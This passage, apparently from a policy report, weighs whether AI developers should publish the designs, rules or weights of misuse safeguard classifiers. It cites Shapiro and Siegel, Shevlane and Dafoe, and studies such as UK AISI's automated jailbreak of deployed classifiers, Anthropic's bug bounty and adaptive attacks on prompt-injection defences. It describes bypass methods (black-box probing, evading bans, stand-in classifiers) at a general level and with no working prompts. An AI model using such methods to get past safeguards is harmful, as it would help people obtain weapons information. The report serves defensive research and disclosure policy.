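In Anderson's model, attackers and testers search at random and never react to each other. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) added strategic behavior. They asked when a government should publish information that terrorists could use, and found that the answer depends partly on the kind of information.

General information, such as the loads on power lines, might help either side find an unknown weakness. Shapiro and Siegel treat its release as a race between the government and terrorists. The government first decides how much to publish, and the more it publishes, the faster both sides find possible targets. Terrorists who search longer may find a better target, but they have to keep people in the field, and meanwhile the government repairs weaknesses. At some point the terrorists stop searching and attack the best target they have found.

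Publication helps the government if it finds and repairs weaknesses much faster than the terrorists find them. The terrorists then gain little from searching, so they attack early and are less likely to hit a valuable target. If the terrorists search much better than the government, any release hurts the government. Shapiro and Siegel think terrorists are highly unlikely to have that advantage, because small underground groups have little capacity for research.

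Their best example of useful openness is US-VISIT, an American border programme that checks visitors' fingerprints against those of known terrorists. Two researchers, Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja, used published performance data on fingerprint readers and found that poor-quality prints could defeat the system. They also found that scanning more fingers from anyone with poor prints improved the system, even against terrorists who knew exactly how it worked. The managers had never considered the problem, so they had not given the data to anyone who could have spotted it.

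Target-specific information reveals a weakness that the government already knows about. With a single target, publication raises the chance that terrorists know of the weakness, but it may lower the chance that an attack succeeds, because more people help protect the target. The danger is roughly the product of these two chances. In a hypothetical case, an attack succeeds 40% of the time, and publication would cut this to 20% but ensure that terrorists know about the weakness. If there was already an 80% chance that they knew, publication lowers the danger from 0.32 to 0.20. If that chance was 10%, publication raises the danger from 0.04 to 0.20.

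The case for publishing a weakness is stronger when attackers probably already know about it, and Shapiro and Siegel suggest asking whether a casual observer could notice it. Anyone can see trains carrying dangerous chemicals near the US Capitol, so reporting them tells attackers little. But if airport detection swabs routinely missed a certain class of explosives, finding out would take substantial research, and Shapiro and Siegel would keep the flaw secret. The same test suits AI safeguards. Everyone can see that a model refuses questions about nerve agents. A type of request that its classifier misses is harder to notice, so there is more reason to keep it secret, especially before the developer has a fix.

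The best argument for publishing a known weakness is that the owner may otherwise not fix it. A chemical plant's owner pays for the damaged plant after an attack but probably not for all the illness and lost business nearby, so the owner spends too little on protection. After the attacks of September 2001, the US nuclear regulator rewrote its rules on which attackers a power plant must be able to defeat. The new rules left out some weapons that intelligence agencies considered a threat, because the industry thought defending against them would cost too much. Government audits that criticised the plants' defences helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. An AI developer doesn't bear all the harm from a successful jailbreak either, so published test results could push it to spend more on safeguards.

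One assumption Shapiro and Siegel make, that the government wants the best for society, fits AI less well because a company also wants to stay ahead of its competitors. In a later article, Swire separated the security and competitive motives for keeping secrets, as the Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* explains. A developer that withholds a classifier's design for security reasons may also be protecting a commercial advantage, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive led to the decision.

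They also assume that attackers are usually poor researchers, though they note that this depends on a group's size and on how much pressure it faces. The Weather Underground, an American militant group of the 1970s, had negligible research capabilities, while al-Qaeda in Afghanistan in the 1990s had research staff. People who attack AI models need neither a large organisation nor a safe territory. Many are hobbyists who do it for fun, and they share what they find. A developer that relies on searching faster than all of them should check that it does.

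### Who can use a published finding

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible articles, and held back the weights of its larger versions, fearing people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Other researchers published similar models in full, borrowing arguments from computer security that attackers could build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Two master's students recreated GPT-2 and released their version, partly to show that holding it back was futile.

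Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether arguments about software flaws apply to AI research. They set out the factors that determine whether attackers or defenders gain more from a publication, and left out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress.

How much a publication helps attackers depends heavily on **counterfactual possession**, meaning what they would have learned without it. They might have discovered the same thing themselves or heard it from other attackers. Researchers often add that someone else would soon have published it, but Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this excuse because every member of a field could use it. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

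A publication does the most for defenders when it contains what attackers already share among themselves. Swire found that the open-source view assumes attackers already know everything important, but the blog Shostack + Friends disputed that assumption. The blog distinguishes a public market for information from a restricted one, in which organisations share with selected partners, and an underground one. Information in the restricted market may never reach attackers, and defenders may never see what circulates underground.

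Attackers must also be able to use the finding. They have to notice the publication and understand it, and they may need a lot of money, equipment or skill that it doesn't provide. Shevlane and Dafoe call a publication sufficient if it contains everything needed to cause harm. They also consider transferability, or how easily knowledge that helps one side can be used by the other. A description of a detection system can help someone avoid detection, but knowing how to build a nuclear weapon does little to help someone design a bunker.

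These factors together imply that publication most helps attackers who can use a finding but could not have made it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe call the **Goldilocks zone**. The zone extends to more skilled attackers if only a handful of scientists could have made the discovery, and to less skilled ones if the publication includes a ready-made tool. Within one publication, the scientific idea can help skilled attackers, the code can help less skilled ones, and the trained weights can help those who can't afford to train a model.

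Defenders benefit from a publication only if they learn something new from it and can use it. Other things being equal, they benefit more when it leads more people to work on a solution. But a good solution has to exist, and defenders have to be able to spread it. A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the system works. The owner of a website can install a fix centrally, while replacing the locks in a city takes thousands of separate decisions.

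Software does well on these last points. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also need little help finding flaws, because new ones keep appearing. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think publishing a software flaw usually makes sense once the vendor has had time to fix it.

They contrast this with a weakness in mechanical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and said that no simple measure short of giving up master keys would fully prevent this. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He came from computer security, where people expect publication to lead to a repair, but locks already installed in buildings around the world can't be updated automatically.

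Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse was often more like the lock. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone and tricked a company into sending money. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Automatic detection doesn't fully solve the problem, because it might require monitoring everyone's conversations and would sometimes flag genuine callers. The companies most likely to need defences, such as Facebook, also employ many AI researchers and could probably make the defensive discoveries themselves.

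Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They based this on their judgement of the relevant factors and did not measure any of them.

### Applying the factors to a safety classifier

The research that worried Shevlane and Dafoe in 2020 gave people new abilities. A paper about a safety classifier describes a defence, so it raises the question of transferability more directly. One of their examples is relevant here: Grover, a University of Washington model built to write and detect fake news. When the researchers used the detector to filter Grover's own articles, the remaining articles were harder to detect, and the detector had to train on many of them to catch up. Shevlane and Dafoe saw this as a reason against making a detector freely available.

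A classifier's weights are the riskiest part to publish because an attacker could use them to test attempts in private. A general description of its design is much less risky. For example, learning that a second classifier checks whatever the first one flags would help an attacker understand the problem but would not let them check a solution.

Publishing the weights would also help attackers because they have little chance of working them out for themselves. The effect of publication is hardest to judge for the classifier's constitution, because attackers can partly guess what it contains.

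The Goldilocks zone for a technical paper on classifiers probably contains people with some training in machine learning who couldn't have designed the system themselves. A novice who wants to make a weapon would get little from the paper, and a government laboratory might not need it. But a jailbreak can be much easier to use than to find. If someone in the zone finds a universal jailbreak and posts it, the novice can copy it without reading the paper. So a developer that considers only the paper's readers underestimates how many attackers it could help. How willing attackers are to share what they find matters as much as how many people are in the zone.

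When a developer updates a hosted classifier on its own servers, every user gets the new version at once, an advantage that Shevlane and Dafoe associated with websites. But while a software patch usually removes a flaw completely, a retrained classifier may still miss a variation of the attack it has just learned to block. Developers can also lower the classifier's threshold while they work on a better solution, though this causes more false positives.

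Publication can also lead more people to look for solutions. An academic who builds a similar classifier may find a weakness that the original shares, but only the developer can fix the original.

Some premises of the 2020 debate no longer hold. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about tools that deceive people, where the weak point was society. Misuse safeguards are meant to stop the harm earlier, inside a system that one company controls, which makes the problem closer to one in software. The 2020 dispute was also about releasing models for anyone to run, whereas developers now keep most of the strongest models on their own servers. They can therefore repair safeguards after publication, which the GPT-2 researchers couldn't do for a model they had released.

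Other changes have made publication riskier. A jailbreak of a text generator in 2020 would have produced fake articles at worst, but today's classifiers guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. If such help gets through, defenders face the same difficulty as in Shevlane and Dafoe's example of viruses with no vaccine. Their rule that greater potential harm magnifies both the benefits and the harms of disclosure therefore matters more now. AI systems that write code have probably also widened the Goldilocks zone to include less skilled attackers, because someone who can't turn a paper into a working program may be able to get a model to do it.

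On balance, a hosted classifier is closer to software than most of the research they had in mind, because one company can repair it centrally. It differs from software in that a repair may be incomplete and knowledge of the defence helps attackers more directly. These considerations favour publishing the general design and being cautious about releasing weights. They do not measure the gains from publishing, and a developer deciding about a particular paper has to know whether those gains are large enough.

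### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse the leading AI model, and 2% succeed. They make another 1,000 attempts on weaker models, and 20% succeed. Each success on the leading model does 10 units of harm, compared with 1 unit on a weaker model, because the leading model gives better help. The leading model's developer must decide whether to publish how its classifier works.

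| What happens | Leading model | Weaker models | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the classifier secret | 20 successes, 200 units | 200 successes, 200 units | 400 |
| It publishes, and only attackers benefit | 30 successes, 300 units | 200 successes, 200 units | 500 |
| Other developers also copy the classifier | 30 successes, 300 units | 100 successes, 100 units | 400 |
| Outsiders also help to improve the original | 18.75 successes, 187.5 units | 100 successes, 100 units | 287.5 |

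In the second row, publication raises the success rate on the leading model from 2% to 3% and has no other effect. In the third, it also cuts the rate on the weaker models from 20% to 10%, which offsets the increase on the leading model. In the last row, outside scrutiny lets the developer cut the leading model's rate to 1.5% after three months. Attackers then succeed against that model 7.5 times in the first three months and 11.25 times in the other nine.

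If that repair is fast enough, publication can be worthwhile even if no other developer copies the classifier. If the leading developer needs m months to get from 3% to 1.5%, there are 15 + 1.25m successful attacks on its model in the year, which is fewer than the 20 under secrecy if the repair takes less than four months. If the repair takes longer, publication can still be worthwhile, but only if other developers copy the classifier too. The last row slightly overstates the benefit of publication because it assumes that they copy it immediately. If they also need three months, the total is 312.5.

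The example also leaves out an effect that Shapiro and Siegel considered important: better protection at one target can send attackers to another. Suppose that, in the third row, the improved safeguards on weaker models lead 200 of the 1,000 attackers there to try the leading model instead. There are then 1,200 attempts on the leading model, of which 36 succeed, and 800 on the weaker models, of which 80 succeed. The total harm is 440 units, so publication does more harm than secrecy even though the attackers who stay with the weaker models succeed less often. Attackers could also move from the leading model to weaker ones, so accounting for movement might instead favour publication.

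The result in this example depends most on how much publication raises the success rate on the leading model. Each percentage point on that model adds 100 units, ten times as much as a point on the weaker models. If publication raised the leading model's rate only from 2% to 2.1%, it would add 10 units, and other developers would offset that by cutting their rate from 20% to 19%. If publication raised the leading model's rate above 4%, even perfect safeguards on every weaker model would not compensate, because those models account for only 200 units. Only improvements to the leading model could then make publication worthwhile.

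The factor of ten is a judgement about how much worse some harms are than others, and for weapons capable of mass casualties it could be far too low. Developers can at least estimate attackers' success rates by red teaming, but no published test appears to have measured how much publication raises them. A direct test would give two equally skilled groups of red teamers the same safeguard and the same amount of time, show the publication to only one group, and compare their success rates. Without such a test, the rise from 2% to 3% is a guess, and the best available evidence concerns what attackers can learn without any publication.

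## What attackers learn by probing and what publication adds

An attacker who has read nothing about a safeguard can still probe it by sending requests and seeing which ones the system answers. An estimate of the harm from publication has to start with how much this probing helps them.

### Probing with nothing published

A request to a guarded model can end in an answer, a refusal by the model or a block by a classifier. An attacker who sees only whether a request got through learns at most one bit of information from it. Some products reveal more. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, pointed out that the programming interface for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 showed which component had blocked a request, and advised developers to make all refusals look alike. A company can therefore reveal part of a safeguard's structure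 through its product without publishing anything about it.

Attackers can quickly learn by probing which requests get through, but not whether the answers are correct. Anthropic notes that someone who wanted to use an answer about a weapon could test it only by trying to follow it, which takes far longer than sending another request.

Most known jailbreak methods require only sending requests to a model and reading its responses. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), lists 34 methods, of which 28 work this way, although three of those also use a substitute model. The other six require access to the model's internals. However, the list covers attacks on language models in general, and the strongest deployed classifiers are a harder target than most.

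Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, defeated the deployed classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against biological misuse. Their attack was automated, using only whether each request was flagged as feedback. Most of the team work at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to the institute's summary, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the attack took about 660,000 requests and $330 against Claude's classifier, and about 800,000 requests and $210 against GPT-5's. On difficult biology questions not used to develop the attack, Claude's answers scored 68% on average, after some further prompting, and GPT-5's scored 76%.

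At those prices, the cost of requests hardly limits anyone, and account bans matter more. UK AISI used accounts that the developers had exempted from bans, and it says the developers would probably have closed an ordinary account after so many blocks. As an illustration, if the classifier blocked half of the 660,000 requests and the developer closed each account after 100 blocks, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. If the developer closed accounts only after 10,000 blocks, the attacker would need 33.

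Monitoring can't limit anything until it detects the pattern. UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, because judging each exchange separately is a weak defence against this kind of attack. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, found that many existing defences struggled to detect misuse in which no single request looks harmful, and that defences that tracked a user's whole sequence of requests did better. The response can still come late. Brown and colleagues describe a scheme to obtain remote jobs under false identities, in which OpenAI closed dozens of accounts only after reviewing past use. The people behind it had probably spread their requests over several accounts or regions.

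The UK AISI result shows that a developer can't rely on hiding a classifier's rules, threshold and weights, because a skilled team got through without the weights or scores. But the team had relevant experience and some help from Anthropic. The institute had spent two years testing leading companies' safeguards, and Anthropic had published the general design of its system about a year earlier and supplied the biology questions for testing it. The project took months, and a researcher at a leading company then needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. A capable person can therefore still have a lot of work to do after reading a technical description. Nobody measured how many requests the team would have saved if Anthropic and OpenAI had told them more.

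### The bug bounty on Constitutional Classifiers

Before Anthropic published the method behind its classifiers, it ran a bug bounty on a prototype, offering to pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. It told the participants how the system was built. Sharma and colleagues reported the results in 2025.

Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes, and invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red teamers and newcomers. They counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 requests and run into the classifiers at least three times. Participants had a description at disclosure level 2. Sharma and colleagues do not report giving them the constitution, the training data or the thresholds.

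Each participant tried to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an average answer from a model without refusal training. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got answered. For most of the programme, they could submit once, learn which of their answers had passed, and try again.

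Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants worked for 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. They calibrated the estimate against participants' self-reported hours, which they say may have made it too high.

Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions at half detail, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. No participant answered more than six at that standard, even with all their reports combined. At half detail, four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest.

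One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak was caused by a deployment fault, which let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Participants came across the fault by using the system. Studying the classifier's design would not have revealed it, because it wasn't part of the design.

The bounty shows that people who know a classifier's general design may still fail to defeat it after thousands of hours. No comparison group worked without a description of the design, so we can't tell whether the description helped participants produce the nine strongest reports.

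The prototype the participants attacked also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, so it was much harder to defeat than a usable product would be. Sharma and colleagues later replayed a sample of the participants' requests against an improved version with a false positive rate of about 1.74%, and fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype. But the participants had aimed those requests at the prototype, so the replay doesn't show how well the improved version would withstand people trying to defeat it.

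Incentives may also have lowered the number of successes. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, about $20 per estimated hour of work. Participants earned the money once an answer had half the detail, so they had little reason to add more. On the other hand, Sharma and colleagues think many of the best reports exploited the grading method and contained less useful help than their scores suggest.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic asked for a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some questions would still expose worrying gaps. His objection is strongest when one good answer is enough to do harm. A partial jailbreak is much less useful for making a weapon that takes many steps, but it is hard to dismiss nine reports of jailbreaks that got answers to most of the questions at half the detail.

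### The public demonstration

After the bounty, Anthropic ran a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025 in which anyone could try to get past a newer version of the classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. The paper was already out, so participants could read about the general design and some of the working details. How many did is unknown. Anthropic also didn't state in its account of the event whether the classifiers in the challenge exactly followed the constitution printed in the paper.

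Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The count may leave out people who failed the first question, since Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing it. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal, one borderline and two not universal, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

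The two events are very weak evidence about the effect of publication. Participants who knew only the architecture found no universal jailbreak, and those who could read the whole paper found one. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, 4,720 hours of work would produce about 1.3 on average. The chance of finding none would be e^(−1.28), or about 28%. Across the 90% interval for the hours, that chance runs from 13% to 42%.

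The events also differed in too many other ways for a clean comparison. The demonstration used less strict classifiers than the bounty's prototype and had eight questions instead of ten. An automated grader gave its participants immediate verdicts, whereas those in the bounty usually got feedback once. Anthropic says the grader made the demonstration easier than a real attack. Leaving the classifiers unchanged all week also made it easier, because in normal operation Anthropic could have investigated users who kept triggering them and updated the system.

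### Informed and uninformed attackers

Research on published defences comes closer to a controlled comparison than either of Anthropic's events, but most of it does not separate the effect of attackers' knowledge from the effect of their effort.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere defeated twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero. The researchers criticise those evaluations for testing mainly against fixed lists of old attacks. They cite Kerckhoffs for the assumption that an attacker knows the design, and in one family of experiments they gave their automated attacker the method section of each defence's paper.

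This study is good evidence for outside scrutiny, because publication let other researchers discover that the defences were much weaker than their designers believed. It does little to show that publication caused the weakness, since defences that fail when someone tries harder may well have failed without a published paper. Two of the study's other results suggest that many of them would have.

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in a contest on prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI system reads on a user's behalf, such as an email. Participants had only limited information about the systems, but together they beat all 40 challenges. A separate test ran an automated attack against four filters meant to stop prompt injection. Google's Model Armor was proprietary, and the other three had published designs. The attack succeeded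 more than 90% of the time against Model Armor and two of the published filters, and 71% of the time against the third. Secrecy did not make Model Armor any harder to beat, though one product is a small sample and the attacker could see the filters' confidence scores, which a developer would normally hide.

In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues also varied what the attacker knew while keeping the defence the same. MELON, another defence against prompt injection, tests for hijacking with a hidden prompt that the attacker presumably doesn't know. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with no explicit knowledge of the defence. When given full knowledge of MELON's paper and implementation, it succeeded 95% of the time, failing about a fifth as often.

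This effect is substantial but may not carry over to misuse safeguards. MELON depends on a hidden prompt, so knowing the system should help an attacker more than it would against a classifier with no comparable secret. The attacker received both the paper and the implementation, which puts the disclosure near level 5, and the experiment cannot separate what each contributed. MELON was also weak before any disclosure. Uninformed attackers already succeeded three times out of four, so publication could add at most 24 percentage points.

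The experiment doesn't measure effort either. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with large computing resources, because they wanted to know whether defences could be broken, not how hard it was. They compared success rates, which don't measure C₀ or C₁, the difficulty of a bypass before and after publication. An attack that reached the same result in a tenth of the time would look the same in their figures, yet time is what matters for a safeguard that works mainly by slowing people down.

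### Refusals and classifiers

Users can get past a model's refusals far more easily than past a good classifier. Sharma and colleagues compared the two on a random 10% of the requests from their bounty. About 16% succeeded against a model without refusal training and about 14% against one with it. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Even the unprotected model's rate was low, probably because participants had changed their questions so much to get past the safeguards that the answers no longer contained what the grader looked for.

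UK AISI's experience fits this. To test the classifiers, its researchers first had to get past the main model's refusals, which they did with a basic jailbreak that a person had found. They describe such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on classifiers. Brown and colleagues tried several methods on six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, allowing each attack only twelve requests per question. Depending on the model and the method, the attacks got between 21% and 86% of fifty harmful multiple-choice questions right. Some of those correct answers came from guessing, and the models were from 2024 and 2025, but twelve requests is far fewer than 660,000.

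The harm from publication, C₀ − C₁, can't be larger than C₀. If a safeguard is easy to bypass when its developer publishes nothing, publishing a description of it can't make it much easier to bypass. This is why publishing a refusal training method does little harm, as long as the model's weights stay private.

Publication can help attackers more when a classifier is strong, because defeating it takes more work. In the demonstration, thousands of hours of work produced one universal jailbreak, and UK AISI's automated attack took hundreds of thousands of requests. A publication that cut those figures by nine tenths would help attackers a lot. Publishing the constitution, the training data or the threshold could save them more probing than publishing the general design, much of which they can learn by using the system.

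The case for caution therefore gets stronger as classifiers improve. A developer gains almost nothing by hiding a classifier that fails within an afternoon, but if the classifier withstands most attackers for weeks, the developer has a delay worth protecting, even if it expects a well-funded team to break through eventually.

### Published designs and released weights

Attackers who have a classifier's weights can test attempts in private and see a score for each one, instead of just a yes or no.

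An attacker without the weights may try to build a substitute. McKenzie and colleagues prepared attacks on an open stand-in, then used them against a different guarded system, where they succeeded on 33% of clearly harmful requests. The stand-in's classifiers used Alibaba's Qwen3, while the target's used Google's Gemma 2 with more elaborate instructions. The researchers had set the target's thresholds so strictly that it refused 15% of harmless requests, which favoured the defender.

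The attack could be hard to detect because most of the work is done on the stand-in. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need to send the target only 40 requests, whereas UK AISI's attack triggered a very large number of blocks. Their success rate was higher, at 71%, when they developed the attack against the target itself and could see which component had blocked each request, but this took 507 hours of computing time on a high-end chip, compared with 15 for the stand-in.

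The target was the researchers' own research system, not a commercial product. They chose which attacks to carry over by testing candidates against the target's separate components, which an outsider could not normally do. They also say that the stand-in attack would not work against classifiers that check an answer while the model is still writing it, as Anthropic's do. So the 33% shows that transfer is possible but gives little idea of how well it would work against a leading developer.

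Their result still matters for publication because, if attacks can transfer between classifiers built from different models, withholding the exact weights does not remove the risk. A published constitution or data recipe might help an attacker build a closer stand-in. McKenzie and colleagues did not test this, since they used a generic stand-in and did not compare it with one based on a published description of the target. But they seem to expect similarity to matter, because they recommend that developers not release safeguard models or close relatives of them, as open weights or through a public moderation service. They also suggest training safeguards on private data, or starting from a model that is not public, so that a stand-in is less like the original.

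A developer that follows this advice can publish how it generates training data from a constitution but keep the data private. A reader could then build a similar classifier, which would share some of the original's mistakes. How many it would share is unknown, and that largely determines how risky level 4 is.

### A direct test

The test suggested in the previous section compares one informed group with one uninformed group. Using four groups instead could measure the effects of several levels of disclosure separately. Researchers would assign red teamers to the groups at random and apply the same request limits, bans and grading to every group.

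| Group | What it receives | What a comparison with the group above would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to the guarded model only | (starting point) |
| 2 | Also a description of the design | The effect of level 2 |
| 3 | Also the constitution and thresholds | The effect of part of level 4 |
| 4 | Also a copy of the classifier to test in private | The effect of releasing the classifier's weights |

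Universal jailbreaks are too rare to be a good measure of whether publication helps attackers. The invented example in the previous section supposed that publication raised attackers' success rate from 2% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3,800 independent attempts in each group. For a gap as wide as MELON's, between 76% and 95%, they would need only about 50 per group. If Anthropic's bounty had split its 183 active participants into two groups, it could have detected an effect of MELON's size, but not the smaller one.

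Better measures would capture partial progress. The researchers could record the hours and requests until a participant's first good answer, the number of questions answered and the number of blocks along the way. Hours and requests approximate the difficulty that C₀ and C₁ represent. Blocks matter because a group that triggers fewer of them is more likely to avoid a ban. The researchers would also need to report how much times vary within each group, along with the average, because a description might greatly help the few best participants without helping most of the others.

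Automated attackers would make the test cheaper, and researchers could run them many times with and without a document, but they might use the document differently from people. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, people collectively succeeded every time on a selected set of challenges, while the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time. Automated tests could therefore miss what a skilled person would do with the same information.

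A developer would have to run this test before publishing. Afterwards, it would be hard to find capable red teamers who didn't already know what was in the paper, and an AI system that helped them might have learned about it in training. Anthropic could have run the comparison during its bounty by giving the architecture description to only half of the participants.

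## What other developers and outside testers gain

Supporters of publishing safeguards expect other developers to adopt them, spreading protection beyond the company that invented them. They also expect outsiders to find weaknesses that the original developer can then fix. Both benefits depend on others copying or testing the published designs.

### Building from a published method

A developer who has read how Anthropic builds its classifiers still has to write a constitution, generate training examples, train a classifier and choose a threshold. At least one other team has done much the same. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual, open-weight classifier that its developers also call a constitutional classifier. They fixed their constitution before generating any training data. For each kind of harm, it covers the behaviour to block and related legitimate contexts, such as journalism,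 legal discussion and support for victims. The team uses these contexts to write harmless examples that share a topic and vocabulary with harmful requests but differ in intent.

*HaloGuard 1.0* criticizes most other guard models for sorting text into a few broad categories, which labels the data without defining the boundary between allowed and prohibited content. Anthropic's list of allowed content addresses the same problem. The paper covers only a classifier for requests, so a company that also wanted to check its model's answers would need an additional safeguard.

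The project shows that another team can use this kind of method without Anthropic's training data or weights. It is harder to say how much Anthropic's paper helped that team. As with attackers, the answer depends on what they would have had without the paper, and a competent team might have arrived at a similar method alone.

Anthropic also uses other people's published work. Cunningham and colleagues trace the linear probes in its newest classifiers to a 2016 academic paper, and their way of training the probes closely resembles one that other researchers published in 2025. They also compare their two-stage system with one that OpenAI had described in its safety documents. The first stage of OpenAI's system looks for sensitive topics, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts. Leading developers evidently read each other's designs, and a level 2 description is enough for that.

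Refusal training is harder for other developers to reuse. OpenAI trains its reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, with a method called deliberative alignment. The models learn the company's safety policies directly and then reason about what is safe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that the method significantly improved on earlier safety training. Another developer can use the method only by training its own model on its own policies, so a company that rents access to someone else's model can't use it.

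Outside researchers have tried training of this general kind, and one of the methods Nguyen and colleagues compared used examples that included reasoning. This is evidence that outsiders can experiment with such methods, but not that a company has made its product safer by copying deliberative alignment. Still, publishing a refusal-training method gives attackers very little while the weights stay private, so even modest adoption would justify publication.

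### Released rules and open classifiers

A developer can save others more work by releasing a finished classifier. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The user gives the model a written policy and some content, and it returns a judgement and its reasoning. The user can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas a traditional classifier learns the rules from thousands of labelled examples and has to be retrained when they change. Gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts.

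Published rules are more useful now than when Anthropic printed its constitution in early 2025, because developers can give them to gpt-oss-safeguard as a policy. Someone could use that constitution this way to get a rough chemical-weapons classifier without training anything. In March 2026 OpenAI released some of its own rules as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces these policies, which developers can use to protect teenagers. OpenAI has also worked with ROOST, an organisation that supports open safety tools, on a guide to writing such policies, the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*.

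The open models are slightly worse than Safety Reasoner, the model OpenAI keeps. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to apply several policies to the same text and get every one right. The larger open model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. The scores are low partly because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If each text came with ten policies, a model that judged each one correctly 92.6% of the time would score about 46%, assuming its mistakes were independent. On a public set of chatbot conversations, the gap was about two points. OpenAI ran all these tests itself, and they cover content moderation in general, so they provide little evidence of how the open models would cope with a determined attacker.

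Meta and Google also release classifiers. Meta's Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, handles both text and images. It sorts content into listed categories of harm, including elections and the abuse of tools that run code. According to Google DeepMind's technical paper *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the first version of ShieldGemma checks text and comes in three sizes, the second checks images, and adopters can train both further for their own purposes. *ShieldGemma 2* criticises some existing classifiers for giving only a verdict of safe or unsafe. Adopters of the image model can supply their own policy and set their own threshold, so a children's website and a medical service could make different choices about false positives.

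All of these tools are free to download, but running them costs money. OpenAI found that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all computing in some of its recent launches. It keeps the cost down by using small, fast classifiers to decide which content the slower model should read. A company that adopts only gpt-oss-safeguard has to find or build that first filter, or pay to check everything. OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that approach for more complex risks, so the open model is probably weakest against the risks where safeguards matter most.

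### How much adoption there is

Hosting pages are the easiest evidence of adoption to find, but the least informative. NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025) and Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* are catalogue pages where customers can get Meta's classifiers. They show that large companies distribute the models, but not that anyone relies on them.

Four organisations, SafetyKit, ROOST, Tomoro and Discord, tested gpt-oss-safeguard before its release. ROOST's chief technology officer praised how well it understood different policies. Discord's role in testing doesn't mean that it now uses the model to moderate its platform. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Fortune that the community seemed to have received the model well (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*). He thought it would probably be useful to small companies that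 couldn't train such a model themselves.

The best-documented users of published safeguards are researchers. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared 15 existing defences against 19 attacks and found that no single defence was best everywhere, but that well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of usefulness. In these combinations, several guards can check the same request and any one of them can block it, so their wrongful blocks add up. Three independent guards that each block 1% of harmless requests would together block about 3%. Luo and Han therefore discarded combinations that made the model's ordinary answers much worse.

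Their recommendations are useful to a company that wants to build protection from available parts. But they tested only single-message attacks by someone who sees nothing but the model's answers. An attacker who has a copy of one of the guards is harder to stop.

The evidence so far indicates that published methods and open classifiers do reach other developers and researchers, but it doesn't include a company that has deployed one and measured how much misuse it stopped. The hypothetical example earlier in this report assumed that copying a published classifier halves attackers' success rate on weaker models, and nothing here confirms an effect of that size.

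### Practising against an open classifier

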